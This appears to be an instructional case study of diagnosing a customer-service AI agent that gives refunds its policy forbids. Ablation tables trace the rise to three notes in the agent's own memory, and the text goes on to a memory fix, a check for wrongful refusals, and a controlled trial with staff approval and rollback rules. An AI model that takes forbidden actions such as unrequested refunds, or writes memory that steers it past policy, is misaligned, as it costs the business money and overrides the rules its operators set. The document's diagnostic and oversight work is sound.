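The engineer selects 400 recorded cases in which the policy forbids an unrequested refund. She runs them all on the current model and current settings, changing one part of the context at a time.

| Context | Unrequested refunds in 400 cases |
|---|---|
| September's | 8 |
| January's | 36 |
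| January's, with September's prompt | 34 |
| January's, with September's order lookup | 35 |
| January's, with the three notes replaced by irrelevant notes of equal length | 12 |
| September's, with the three notes added | 31 |

The cases are the same in every row, so more serious problems can't explain the rise from 8 to 36. The current model reproduces September's rate of 2% when given September's context, so a change of model or settings alone is unlikely to be the cause. Replacing the three notes removes most of the rise, and adding them to September's context brings most of it back.

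Between the second row and the fifth, 27 cases changed from a refund to no refund and three changed the other way. The refund rate therefore fell by 6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 3.4 to 8.6. The remaining gap between 12 and 8 could easily be due to chance.

The smallest adequate change is to remove the three notes from the agent's memory, keep a copy, and hold any new note about refunds until an employee has compared it with the original case. Without that check, the agent could write the same advice again. Clearing the whole memory would also remove notes that help with other work, and a stricter prompt would leave the cause in place.

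Removing notes lets the software retrieve the next closest ones, which might contain similar advice. The engineer therefore reruns the 400 cases with the edited memory exactly as the shop would use it, and finds 13 unrequested refunds. She also runs 200 cases in which the customer asks for a refund they are entitled to. The agent grants 190 with the old memory and 188 with the new one, so there is no sign of a large rise in needless refusals.

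For the follow-up check, the manager gives a random half of customers the agent with the edited memory. Each half needs its own memory store, because otherwise the new version would read notes the old version wrote. The manager counts the refunds the agent attempts, since staff are still blocking some of them. If the true rates are 9% and 3%, about 240 relevant conversations in each half give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

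Before the trial begins, she writes down the condition for reversing the change. If the share of due refunds granted on request is at least 10 percentage points lower with the edited version, she will restore the old notes and keep staff approval in place while the engineer looks for another remedy. Detecting a fall from 95% to 85% takes about 140 requests for due refunds in each half of the trial. Detecting a fall to 93% would take about 2,200 in each half, so the trial could miss a small loss. She therefore asks staff to keep reviewing a sample of refusals.

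If unrequested refunds stay above 5%, she leaves the notes out and the engineer resumes looking for causes. If they fall below 5% and customers still receive the refunds they are due, she extends the edited memory to everyone, ends staff approval and continues the monthly probes. If the rate rises above 5% again, staff approval resumes the same day, and the engineer first checks the notes added since the trial.
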